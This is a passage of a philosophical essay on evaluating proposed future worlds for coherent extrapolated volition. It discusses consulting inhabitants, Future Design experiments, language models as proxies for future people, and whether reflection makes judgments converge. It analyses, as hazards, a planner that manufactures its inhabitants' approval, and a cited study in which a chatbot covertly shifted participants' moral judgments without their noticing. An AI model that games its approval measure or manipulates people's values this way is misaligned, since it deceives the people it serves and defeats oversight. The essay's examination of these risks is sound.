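Organisers who want to hear from the inhabitants beforehand could count their complaints and ignore their approval. A planner that benefits from approval has a reason to produce it, so any objection that remains probably concerns something the planner couldn't fix or didn't notice. This rule ignores Ines's gratitude for existing but would still count a report from her that her life is wretched. If simulated uploads complain that they can't tell their own memories from the ones a company sold them, the organisers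 have found a defect they might have missed.

However, the organisers must not simply prefer the world with fewer complaints. If everyone who doesn't approve complains, A has 20 complaints for every 100 inhabitants and B has one, so the ranking would be the same as before. Complaints should start an inquiry, and a lack of complaints should not count in a world's favour. The organisers might find that most of A's complaints are about land disputes, which living people would accept as an ordinary drawback of freedom, and that B's one objector describes something appalling.

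Moret relies on victims to oppose their own suffering. This is plausible for a simulated deer in constant fear, but it doesn't protect contented servants if their servitude is bad for them. Someone else would have to examine how their designers made them and judge their treatment on grounds other than whether they object.

### Asking each world's inhabitants about the others

Because there is no common scale, another approach is to have each population judge both worlds. In this extension of the example, the figures for each population's opinion of the other world are also invented.

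| Who answers | Approve of A | Approve of B |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | 60% | 20% |
| A's inhabitants | 80% | 10% |
| B's inhabitants | 5% | 99% |

Each row now applies one set of standards to both worlds, so the organisers can compare the figures within a row. The figures show that each world's inhabitants prefer their own world. Two of the three groups favour A, but the organisers shouldn't count groups as votes, because the planner could create a tie by adding a world C whose inhabitants think like B's.

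A population that prefers another world would be far more informative than one that prefers its own. If 70% of B's inhabitants said that A was better, they would be disagreeing with what their schools had taught them, so the organisers couldn't attribute the answer to their upbringing in B. If they preferred B, the organisers would learn less, because a planner can design a world that makes its inhabitants loyal to it.

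The organisers should ask Ines which world would be better for a person to be born into. If they asked whether she wishes that A had come about instead, they would be asking whether she wishes she had never existed. With either question, she would still have to judge A from a description, with no experience of having a body, and the engineers who briefed her would have to choose what to include.

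### Discounting tainted preferences

The organisers could also examine how each inhabitant came to approve of her world. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own only if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to the process. To apply a similar test, the engineers would tell each simulated inhabitant how her opinion arose, and discount it if she rejected the process.

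The test could separate two versions of Tomas. In one, he explored hundreds of simulated gardens and gradually came to like them more than his farm, and he is content when he is told this. In the other, the company weakened his memories of the farm while he slept, and he is furious when he finds out. Both versions approved of the upload world before the engineers told them what had happened, but only the first version's approval would count. If 60 of every 100 inhabitants of B resembled the second version, B's approval rate would fall from 99% to 39%.

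Unfortunately, a planner that can shape what people think of their world can also shape what they think of that influence. A digital servant that learns its designers gave it a love of service might say it is grateful to them. Its gratitude is not obviously different from that of a violinist who is glad her parents made her practise. Before uploading Tomas, the engineers could ask him which changes he would accept, just as the official on the panel of five set conditions for her own simulation. They could not do this for Ines or the servant, because neither has an earlier self to ask.

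Arbital's answer to the thousand-year problem is to look for an abstract standard of which changes are improvements, such as the three kinds that extrapolation makes, instead of relying on the changed person's opinion. By that standard, a preference that came from altered memories doesn't count even if the person endorses it. People alive now would have to set this standard, as well as any rule about which kinds of mind a planner may create. Since they must set the standards anyway, they might as well try to speak for the inhabitants directly.

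### Living people as proxies

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has developed a method for this called Future Design, in which some members of a group play an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the rest. In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya, Saijo and colleagues tested the method on students at a Japanese university.

The researchers analysed the decisions of 180 students in 60 groups of three. The groups formed chains of five, and each group stood for one generation. The first group in a chain could choose between 3,600 yen to share (option A) and 2,700 yen (option B). Option A cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, whereas option B left them unchanged. A chain that always chose B would earn 2,700 yen in every generation, while one that always chose A would earn 3,600, then 2,700, then 1,800 and so on. Later groups couldn't reward or punish earlier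 ones.

In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate for the groups that would follow. This representative's pay still came from the current group's share, so the role conflicted with their financial interest. The instructions referred only to groups and subgroups, not generations.

Groups with a representative chose the sustainable option B in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) for groups without one. Each representative was one of three members, so they could not outvote the other two. Before the final decision, 70% of representatives favoured B, as did 54% of the other members of their groups, compared with 28% of members in groups without a representative. The representative made the most difference in groups with less generous members. A questionnaire identified the students who tended to care about other people's earnings. When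 at least one member of a group did not, B won in 13 of 21 groups with a representative and in none of the 9 without. When all three members did, B won in 8 of 14 groups with a representative and 7 of 16 without one.

Groups could read the earlier choices in their chain on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions weren't independent. Among the twelve groups that went first, 5 of the 7 with a representative chose B, compared with 1 of the 5 without one. This difference is in the same direction as the overall result, but the sample is tiny. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have tried to do what they thought the professors wanted, and that participants had seen the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

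Later studies mostly point in the same direction. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, moved the method from the laboratory to a public deliberation in a Japanese municipality. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had individuals play the game alone. Some first imagined themselves in the next generation and wrote a request to the present one, then decided from their own position. This made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

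Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, studied a policy choice rather than a game. In their online survey in Taiwan, which drew 950 valid responses, about half of the respondents answered five open questions about life in the future and took the role of future people. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing policy by 11%, although respondents paid nothing for their choice. Kuo and colleagues also report weaker results from other researchers. In Bangladesh, imaginary future generations influenced rural residents but had little effect on urban ones, and another study found no effect on willingness to donate to environmental organisations.

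These experiments suggest that a proxy can make a group care more about the people who come after it, but they don't show that a proxy knows what those people value. In the game, everyone knew that the next group wanted more yen, and the current group's choice wouldn't change who was in the next group or what they wanted. The game therefore leaves out what makes the inhabitants of the upload world hard to consult. A proxy for Ines would have to decide whether to represent what she will want after growing up there or what would be good for someone who had not yet grown up anywhere.

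### Language models in the same role

A language model could act as the proxy in thousands of discussions at once. Maruyama's *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI* describes a project to test one as a "virtual future generation" that draws on scientific evidence. The published abstract reports no results yet. Other researchers have completed experiments on related uses.

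Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that listens to a discussion, suggests three kinds of people who are missing from it, and generates their likely objections. They tried it with 19 students at an assembly on how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The tool often proposed a local business owner, and the students then included costs to small businesses in their questions for an expert panel. Most students found the tool useful, but some thought the generated questions were too general, and one warned that it could become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people. The university could invite a real business owner to check the tool's output, but no organiser could do that with Ines.

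In a 2026 workshop, participants talked with four AI characters representing young Europeans from 2040. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) reports that participants found it difficult to design policy for people whose values are largely unknown, and that they found some of the characters' answers too specific. The richest conversations were about a set of imaginary belongings from the future, which participants could explain in several ways. A model that speaks as one specific inhabitant can hide how uncertain people should be about that inhabitant.

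The only large randomised test among these studies concerned persuasion. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or the same content in an AI-written letter. Some letters were written as if from an unnamed future person, and others as if from the parent's own grown-up child. Among the 1,654 parents in the main analysis, those who read a letter felt more concern for future generations than those who read the report, but the letters had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child were no more effective than those from a stranger. The estimates for donations are compatible with a rise of up to about ten percentage points. The analysis excluded parents who hadn't opened both scenarios,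 and the letter groups ended up smaller than the control group, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

None of these studies measures whether a model represents future people correctly. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their answers with preferences people have expressed. Jang and colleagues could show that their simulated Koreans were wrong because real Koreans had answered the same questions. The inhabitants of a proposed world have expressed no preferences, so a model can represent them only as a trustee, acting on a view of their interests that somebody else must supply.

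Researchers could test part of this ability on the past. They could train a model only on text written before 1970, ask it to answer General Social Survey questions as Americans of the 2020s would, and compare its answers with the real ones. Historians could try the same task while ignoring what they know of later events, though it would be hard to ensure that they did. A good score would show that the model can predict how values change over fifty years of ordinary history. It would be weaker evidence that the model can predict values in worlds where a planner had chosen them, and the test wouldn't measure whether any of these values were worth having.

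## Whether extrapolated judgments would agree

If living people have to set the standards for judging a proposed world, it matters which people set them, unless everyone would reach the same standards after enough thought. If everyone's extrapolated judgment of the upload plan were the same, organisers could simulate five officials and get the answer the rest of humanity would have given. If people would still disagree after extrapolation, or disagree even more, the choice of whose judgment to extrapolate could decide whether the plan goes ahead.

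Agreement wouldn't make the verdict right. People who start with the same prejudice might all keep it, and a poor simulation can show agreement that doesn't exist. In one case, simulated Koreans gave nearly uniform answers to questions that divided real Koreans.

### Agreement on what to avoid and on what is best

People can agree about which worlds to avoid without agreeing about which is best. A farmer and a software engineer may both reject any world that keeps children in constant pain, but disagree about whether a simulated city is a better home than a real village. Picking the best of a thousand tolerable worlds requires much more agreement than blocking terrible ones, because a small difference in values can change which world ranks first.

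Yudkowsky argues that CEV should need less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. He writes that this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

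Extrapolated judgments can also disagree because of the extrapolation process rather than any difference between the people. Suppose engineers extrapolate an official many times, giving her the same arguments in a different order each time, and she approves the upload plan in 70% of the runs. Her driver also approves in 70% of his. If the engineers run each of them once, the two will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but replacing her with him wouldn't change the chance of approval. The organisers should then worry about the order of the arguments, not the choice of person. If the driver approves in only 20% of his runs, the choice of person matters a great deal. Organisers can't distinguish these two situations if they run each simulation only once.

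### Reasons to expect convergence

Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. In the upload case, one reviewer might put the probability that uploads are conscious at 90% and another at 10%. Both then learn of evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if uploads are conscious than if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by 1,000, which raises their probabilities to 99.99% and 99.1%. The gap between them falls from 80 percentage points to less than one.

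*Change My View?* (2026) summarises general mathematical results on when rational people's judgments agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that the predictions of two people who reason by Bayes' rule will converge if they see the same endless stream of evidence and neither starts out dogmatic. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior probabilities must assign an event the same current probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

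Critics of Aumann's theorem mostly attack the assumption of a common prior. *The Complexity of Agreement* considers the reply that people's opinions differ only because their life experiences do, and asks how confident anyone should be in an opinion if different genes would have given them the opposite one. Someone who asks this about her own attachment to having a body may come to hold it less firmly.

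These theorems cover beliefs about events. Two reviewers could assign the same probability to every fact about uploads and still disagree about whether living without a body is a loss. Evidence may also be unable to settle some disagreements that look factual. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that Christianity holds that each person has an indivisible soul, while Buddhism denies it. An upload would behave the same way whether or not it had the person's soul, so observing uploads wouldn't settle whether the person had survived.

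Other disagreements come from limited thinking. According to *Bounded Morality* (2026), people with identical values can reach different conclusions if one considers more of those affected and another thinks further ahead. One reviewer of the upload plan might consider everyone from infants to the technicians who maintain the software, while another considers how a single family would fare over two centuries. An extrapolated reviewer would have time to do both, so this kind of disagreement should shrink.

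Humans also share a good deal of psychology. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, loves some other people and resents being cheated, and people in very different societies recognise an accusation of inconsistency. People who change their minds after long reflection can often give reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves. This suggests that reflection has some direction, though it doesn't show that the direction is the same for everyone.

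Leibo and colleagues use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the expectation that ideal reasoners would end up with one ethics, and they cite Yudkowsky as an example. They consider the axiom optional, much as geometers can keep or replace Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and would rather design AI on the expectation that moral disagreement will last. Yudkowsky's paper does not fit the axiom neatly, because he thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying theory of morality to find. CEV can leave disputed questions open, so it depends less on convergence than a verdict on the whole upload plan does.

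### Moorhouse and MacAskill's case against

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues in detail against expecting convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They draw on an earlier essay's premise that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If so, two people who agree about nearly everything could each think the other's ideal future would lose most of that value. Agreeing that a proposed world is acceptable is much easier than agreeing on an ideal one.

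Moorhouse and MacAskill first argue that present agreement is weak evidence that extrapolated judgments would agree. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both support building hospitals. If technology allowed them to redesign minds, the first might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in the result. The upload plan could likewise attract wide support for ending disease but none for any particular way of tuning people's experiences afterwards.

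This argument is convincing about the best worlds but less so about the worst. Most people think agony is bad in itself, not only because it interferes with their plans. Some of their present agreement is therefore about ends, and reflection would have to undo it before they disagreed about a world full of suffering.

Pressure to conform also makes present agreement look deeper than it is. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate or trade with others. Powerful countries have changed the values of weaker ones, as when Britain pressed other states to abolish slavery. Such agreement might disappear if people reflected in private. But Yudkowsky wants extrapolated people to influence one another, so whether it disappears in a simulation depends partly on how much contact the engineers allow.

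Moorhouse and MacAskill's third reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whatever their directions, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction puts them far apart. Later generations could diverge faster, because they could alter their own minds and choose AI advisers with different training and personalities.

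Better advice would help with factual mistakes, and with errors of logic that people recognise once they are pointed out. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this but doubt that better advice would lead people with different starting points to agree. They add that people may not want to act on the judgments they would reach after reflection. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

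That last point matters less for evaluating a proposed world, because organisers can use a simulated person's conclusion even if the living person would ignore it, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill want to predict what powerful people will do. But if she is unwilling to follow the conclusion, it is harder to call it hers.

### Realism and antirealism

In their main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two views about the nature of morality. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Reflection could then lead people to the same answers for the same reason it does in mathematics, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely if realism is true. But they expect the correct view to seem weird or even alien to most people. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates a person, people may avoid learning truths that would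 require too much sacrifice. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth without changing their behavior, as many people do when they believe they should give more to charity.

Both problems concern motivation, and an evaluation can largely avoid them. The engineers can make sure that a simulated reviewer hears the unwelcome arguments, and she only has to report what she believes. If moral realism is true, agreement is therefore more likely in an evaluation than in the future society that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss. A more serious difficulty is that reflection may not be a reliable way to find moral truths, even if they exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that some false ideas may be so catchy that people who merely consider them adopt them permanently. A simulated discussion lasting a thousand years would give such ideas plenty of time to spread, and everyone might converge on a mistake.

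Antirealists deny that such independent moral truths exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what it is good for a person to promote depends on that person's own attitudes. On the simplest version, one world is better than another if you prefer it, and people have different preferences. On a more refined version, it is better if you would prefer it after some idealising process, such as learning all the facts and removing contradictions.

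People's refined preferences will agree only if their idealising processes converge. A subjectivist can't comfortably insist that one process is objectively correct, since people usually become subjectivists because they doubt objective standards. If each person reflects in their own preferred way, the outcome depends on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters, which are settings that facts and logic leave open. Some concern what is valuable. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, and still disagree about which of a vast range of unfamiliar experiences are best. Others concern how to reflect, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, or how far someone may move from their original opinions.

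People with different parameters can still reach the same verdict. In an invented example, everyone gives a plan 3 points for ending disease, subtracts w points for each unit of liberty it removes, and rejects it if the score is negative. The value of w varies from person to person. The upload plan removes 10 units, so it scores 3 − 10w, and anyone whose w is above 0.3 rejects it. If people's weights after reflection range from 0.4 to 0.9, they all reject the plan despite disagreeing about the weight. A milder plan that removes 5 units scores 3 − 5w, so people accept it if their weight is below 0.6 and reject it if their weight is higher. The choice of base would matter for that plan.

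How much the judgments agree therefore depends on the proposal as well as on the people judging it. As planners' proposals improve, more of the proposals will probably fall into the disputed range. This fits Moorhouse and MacAskill's expectation that people will stop agreeing once they have dealt with obvious problems such as curable disease and extreme poverty.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes two groups who both want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI but might disagree profoundly about what should come next. One group wants the future to remain recognisably human, while the other thinks a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. He still thinks views relying on convergence are "not totally doomed".

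Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt the popular middle position that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to the same narrow target. Something else would have to make people converge, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and that would probably affect other minds too. This reasoning again depends on the target being narrow. A shared dislike of pain and loneliness could lead nearly all humans to reject a miserable world, even if a mind without those feelings saw nothing wrong with it.

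### Carlsmith on the limits of idealised values

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether extrapolation gives a definite answer even for one person. He examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith could instead choose a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands, but his galactic self tells him this would be a dreadful mistake.

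If a much cleverer adviser disagreed with Carlsmith about arithmetic, there would be a correct answer independent of both of them. On the view he examines, questions about value have no such independent answer, because the ideal self's attitudes are supposed to determine what is valuable. He therefore needs a way to tell whether the galactic version of himself is an improvement or merely a stranger with the same origins, and he considers three.

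One way to extrapolate a person's judgment is to give them all the facts, but people's values often depend on the order in which they meet ideas and other people, and full information may not remove this effect. Full information also doesn't determine which of two conflicting desires should give way. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading the novel is part of becoming better informed, and he can't settle that by learning more facts.

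Another option is to let the person's present preferences determine how they should reflect. Those preferences may also conflict, and relying on them would mean that nobody could be wrong about how to reflect. The remaining option is to use the method that the idealised person would choose, which is circular. Many bad methods would also pass that test, since people who have been successfully brainwashed can be grateful for it.

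Carlsmith allows that different methods might happen to give similar results, or that some vagueness may be tolerable. Hardly any plausible ideal version of him would want to devote his resources to eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that this would be a mistake, even if those versions disagree about what would be best. His argument therefore weakens a ranking of good worlds more than a test for terrible ones. But someone still has to decide which versions are plausible. If engineers discard every simulated official who comes to love compulsory uploading, on the assumption that she went wrong somewhere, the remaining versions will agree that it is terrible.

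### Two toy models of reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate their point about reflection with a diagram of random walks, in which each view wanders away from a shared starting point. A simple version puts opinions on a line. Each step of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction, independently of everyone else. If two people start g₀ units apart, then after n steps:

typical gap = √(g₀² + 2n)

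The typical gap here is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. If two people start in the same place and take 100 steps each, the typical gap between them is √200, or about 14 units.

In the opposite model, each step removes a fixed share r of the gap, because both people are approaching the same conclusion:

gap = g₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

If the gap starts at 10 and shrinks by 5% a step, it falls to about 0.06 after 100 steps. Real reflection could combine the two processes, so that people are pulled steadily towards a common answer but also take random steps. All three versions in the table start with a gap of 10.

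| Steps | Random walks | Shrinking gap | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 0 | 4.5 |

With both processes, people come closer together until the typical distance between them is about 4.5. With more reflection, that distance stays about the same.

Both simple models have their conclusions built in. In the random walk, an argument is equally likely to push two people together or apart, although strong evidence that uploads are conscious would push almost everyone the same way. In the shrinking model, everyone approaches the same destination. If two people are instead approaching destinations 6 units apart, their gap will fall from 10 to 8.4 in ten steps, which looks like convergence, but it will never fall below 6.

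To test which model is more accurate, researchers would have to measure people's opinions repeatedly over a long period of reflection. If reflection is mostly a random walk, people who start with the same opinion should drift apart. If people are approaching one answer, their starting opinions should gradually stop predicting their final ones. The researchers would need to keep some participants apart, because conformity also makes opinions converge, and give matched participants the same arguments in different orders. They would also need to ask about goals, not just means, because agreement on how to reduce hospital waiting times is weak evidence that people would agree on compulsory uploading.

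### What deliberation does to people's opinions

The best-known recent evidence for convergence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed 47 policy proposals (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). They read balanced briefings, questioned experts, and talked in moderated groups of about 13. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus, and they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, which reduced the pressure to conform. A comparison group of 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questions.

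Republicans and Democrats were extremely polarised on 26 of the proposals before the weekend. By the end, the parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of these, while the comparison group hardly changed. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the strictest immigration measures and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that a later poll in the series, on democratic reform, also reduced polarisation on several questions.

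The Dallas changes mostly faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the participants' average scores.

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
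| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

These averages cover all participants, so they don't show the distance between the parties. But participants on both sides moved towards the middle over the weekend, then went much of the way back. The lasting effect on policy opinions seems to disappear when participants are compared with the voters who stayed at home.

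Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine a deliberative poll, which is meant to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh. It does matter for predicting where longer reflection would lead. They mention that memories fade and that people return to their usual friends and media. If participants forgot the arguments, an extrapolated person with a perfect memory might have kept the new opinion. But if the weekend's company and friendly setting had sustained the opinion, the extrapolated person might lose it too. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

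Discussion can also push people apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of mostly liberal Boulder talked with one another, as did residents of mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, while opinions within each group became more alike. Researchers use the term "group polarisation" for this shift towards a more extreme version of a group's original opinion.

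The Dallas groups were politically mixed and had moderators and balanced briefings, which probably explains much of the difference. An extrapolation that lets simulated people talk only to their neighbours could therefore produce agreement within each town but widen the gap between towns. Even a good mixed panel may not converge. The Korean reactor poll helped undecided people make up their minds but didn't much change the balance between the two sides.

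A brief conversation with a chatbot can make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to shift their judgment on four scenarios, and no such instructions on another four. Participants' judgments moved in the instructed direction, and didn't change after the neutral conversations. The effects were large, at 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 two weeks later. Participants didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it equally convincing with and without those instructions.

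The changes that followed four days of balanced discussion faded within ten months, while those that followed a brief attempt at manipulation grew stronger over two weeks. The periods and questions differ, but a lasting opinion does not always come from careful reflection. The chatbot study was small and measured each direction over a short period. It also supports Carlsmith's worry, since people with the same starting opinion could end up on different sides depending on which conversation they had.

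People's own accounts of their moral judgments don't always show whether they were persuaded or conformed. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants judged moral dilemmas and then learned that a group of people or an AI model disagreed with them. One had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI suggested that the situation was ambiguous. This participant may have heard a good argument or may have given in. Another reread the question and decided that their original answer was more moral.

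### Value change across countries

Whole societies have had much longer to change their minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, an international series of opinion surveys, as evidence that countries tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer. They offer several explanations other than reflection for this apparent convergence on liberal values. Liberal countries may have happened to win the important wars, industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes, or global trade may encourage countries to conform.

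People's values may be diverging. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values had moved apart overall, though neighbouring countries had become more alike. The divergence was greatest on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest.

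Countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. If support for some freedom rises from 40% to 80% in one country and from 30% to 45% in another, both have become more liberal, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 35. The second country might catch up later, or it might settle at a different level. Forty years of surveys can't show which will happen. They also don't show what people would have concluded by thinking about the question, because incomes, governments and populations changed over the same period.

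### From a weekend to idealised reflection

The Dallas poll is good evidence against the claim that political opponents always harden their positions when they discuss their differences. But it covers only the first few steps of reflection, under one set of conditions. In the toy models, a gap that has begun to shrink may close completely, stop halfway or reopen, and a weekend is too short to tell which will happen. The proposals were also about taxes, immigration and similar policies, where opponents may share many aims and disagree about how to achieve them. Discussion could affect views on giving up the human body quite differently.

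Persistent disagreement in ordinary life is limited evidence that extrapolated judgments would differ. Leibo and colleagues say that some disputes persist despite more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to assume convergence, but even educated people hear arguments selectively, want to please their friends and have only a lifetime to think. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) discusses disputes that, by definition, persist even under conditions favourable to dialogue and involve several coherent moral frameworks that support opposing answers. This definition can't establish that any particular dispute would survive idealised reflection.

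A study that followed people through a year of reading and discussion would be much more informative than a weekend study, especially if it varied the order of the arguments and tested opinions again long after the meetings ended. It would still cover only a tiny part of the reflection Yudkowsky has in mind. For the upload plan, organisers have fairly good reason to expect wide agreement that a world of constant agony is unacceptable. They have no comparable reason to expect agreement on whether painless immortality is worth the compulsory loss of a body, so they can't assume that five officials would answer as everyone else would.

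## Combining the judgments and testing whether the base decides the result

If people's extrapolated judgments of the upload plan conflict, the rule for combining them determines how many objectors it takes to stop a plan, whether strong objections count for more than weak ones, and what happens if people can't agree. Every rule protects some people and lets others block or exploit the result.

### Near-unanimity, majority rule and vetoes

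Organisers could copy CEV's caution by requiring 95% approval for a proposed world. That would protect people from changes they would hate, but any group larger than 5% could block every proposal. When nothing passes, the present world continues, which is worse for hungry people than for comfortable ones. A blocking group could also demand favours in return for its approval, even if it had no real objection.

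Yudkowsky thought this caution could be a problem if it also applied to the system's own rules. If changing them required near-unanimity, people might never get far beyond the programmers' first attempt. He therefore favoured compromise when setting ordinary rules, but would let a side with a strong enough win rewrite the rules for making rules.

Simple majority rule gives each person the same influence and stops small groups from blocking a decision to extract concessions, but it doesn't protect the minority, which can be as large as 49%. It may also fail to produce a winner when comparing more than two worlds. In this invented example, three groups of equal size rank three versions of the plan.

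| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Compulsory uploading | Voluntary uploading | No uploading |
| Believers in free choice | Voluntary uploading | No uploading | Compulsory uploading |
| People who put family first | No uploading | Compulsory uploading | Voluntary uploading |

The third group would rather keep their bodies, but if anyone uploads, they want everyone to, so that families stay together. Two thirds of people prefer compulsory uploading to voluntary, two thirds prefer voluntary uploading to none, and two thirds prefer none to compulsory. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. Whichever version wins, a majority prefers another, and if the organisers put the versions to a vote two at a time, the order of the votes determines the winner.

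A veto can belong to a person or group, or it can be a fixed limit that no amount of approval overrides. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend such a limit for AI systems in general. They argue that developers should train AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even when people prefer otherwise, and should accommodate different values only within that limit. They also doubt that negotiation can replace the limit, because people whose values violate it may agree on something that violates it too.

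A floor for proposed worlds could rule out any society that keeps some of its inhabitants in constant agony. This would protect animals and digital minds even if nobody had extrapolated their judgments. But whoever writes the floor gains a lot of power, and Yudkowsky refused to write one for CEV. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights, but thought that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. A mistaken floor does less damage in an evaluation than it would in CEV, because it can block a good world but can't impose a bad one, and the organisers can correct it before the next proposal.

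### Strength of preference

Under Yudkowsky's rule for coherence, a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. For example, if 60 people each score a plan +1 and 10 each score it −7, the total is −10 and the plan fails. This protects people who have a lot to lose, such as someone whose religion forbids leaving the body when their neighbours only mildly prefer that everybody uploads.

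People who answer for themselves can exploit this rule by exaggerating. A good enough simulation might measure the strength of their wishes directly, but the rule would still give great power to people whose wishes are sincere and extreme. One person who sincerely scored a plan at minus a million could outweigh the combined scores of everyone else in a city. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same difficulty for one person choosing between moral theories. A theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human could determine her decisions, even if she thinks it is almost certainly false.

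Giving everyone the same limited amount of influence to divide among the questions avoids this. Suppose 100 people each have ten points to divide between two questions, whether to ban staying behind and who should own the software that runs the upload world. Sixty favour the ban but care mainly about ownership, so they put one point towards the ban and nine towards ownership. The other forty put all ten points against the ban. They defeat it by 400 points to 60, and the sixty decide who owns the software. Nobody gains influence by caring more about everything, although someone who can guess how others will use their points can save her own for close contests.

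A points budget needs at least two questions. If the organisers ask only whether to accept the whole upload plan, everyone spends all their points on it, and the result is the same as a majority vote. To avoid this, the planner would have to present the disputed parts of the plan as separate questions.

### A parliament of views

Bargaining lets people find a compromise that wasn't among the original options. Newberry and Ord develop a version that Nick Bostrom first suggested for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. Arbital applies the idea to CEV, with delegates who represent extrapolated people.

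If 60 of 100 delegates agree, ordinary majority voting gives them no reason to bargain with the other 40. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

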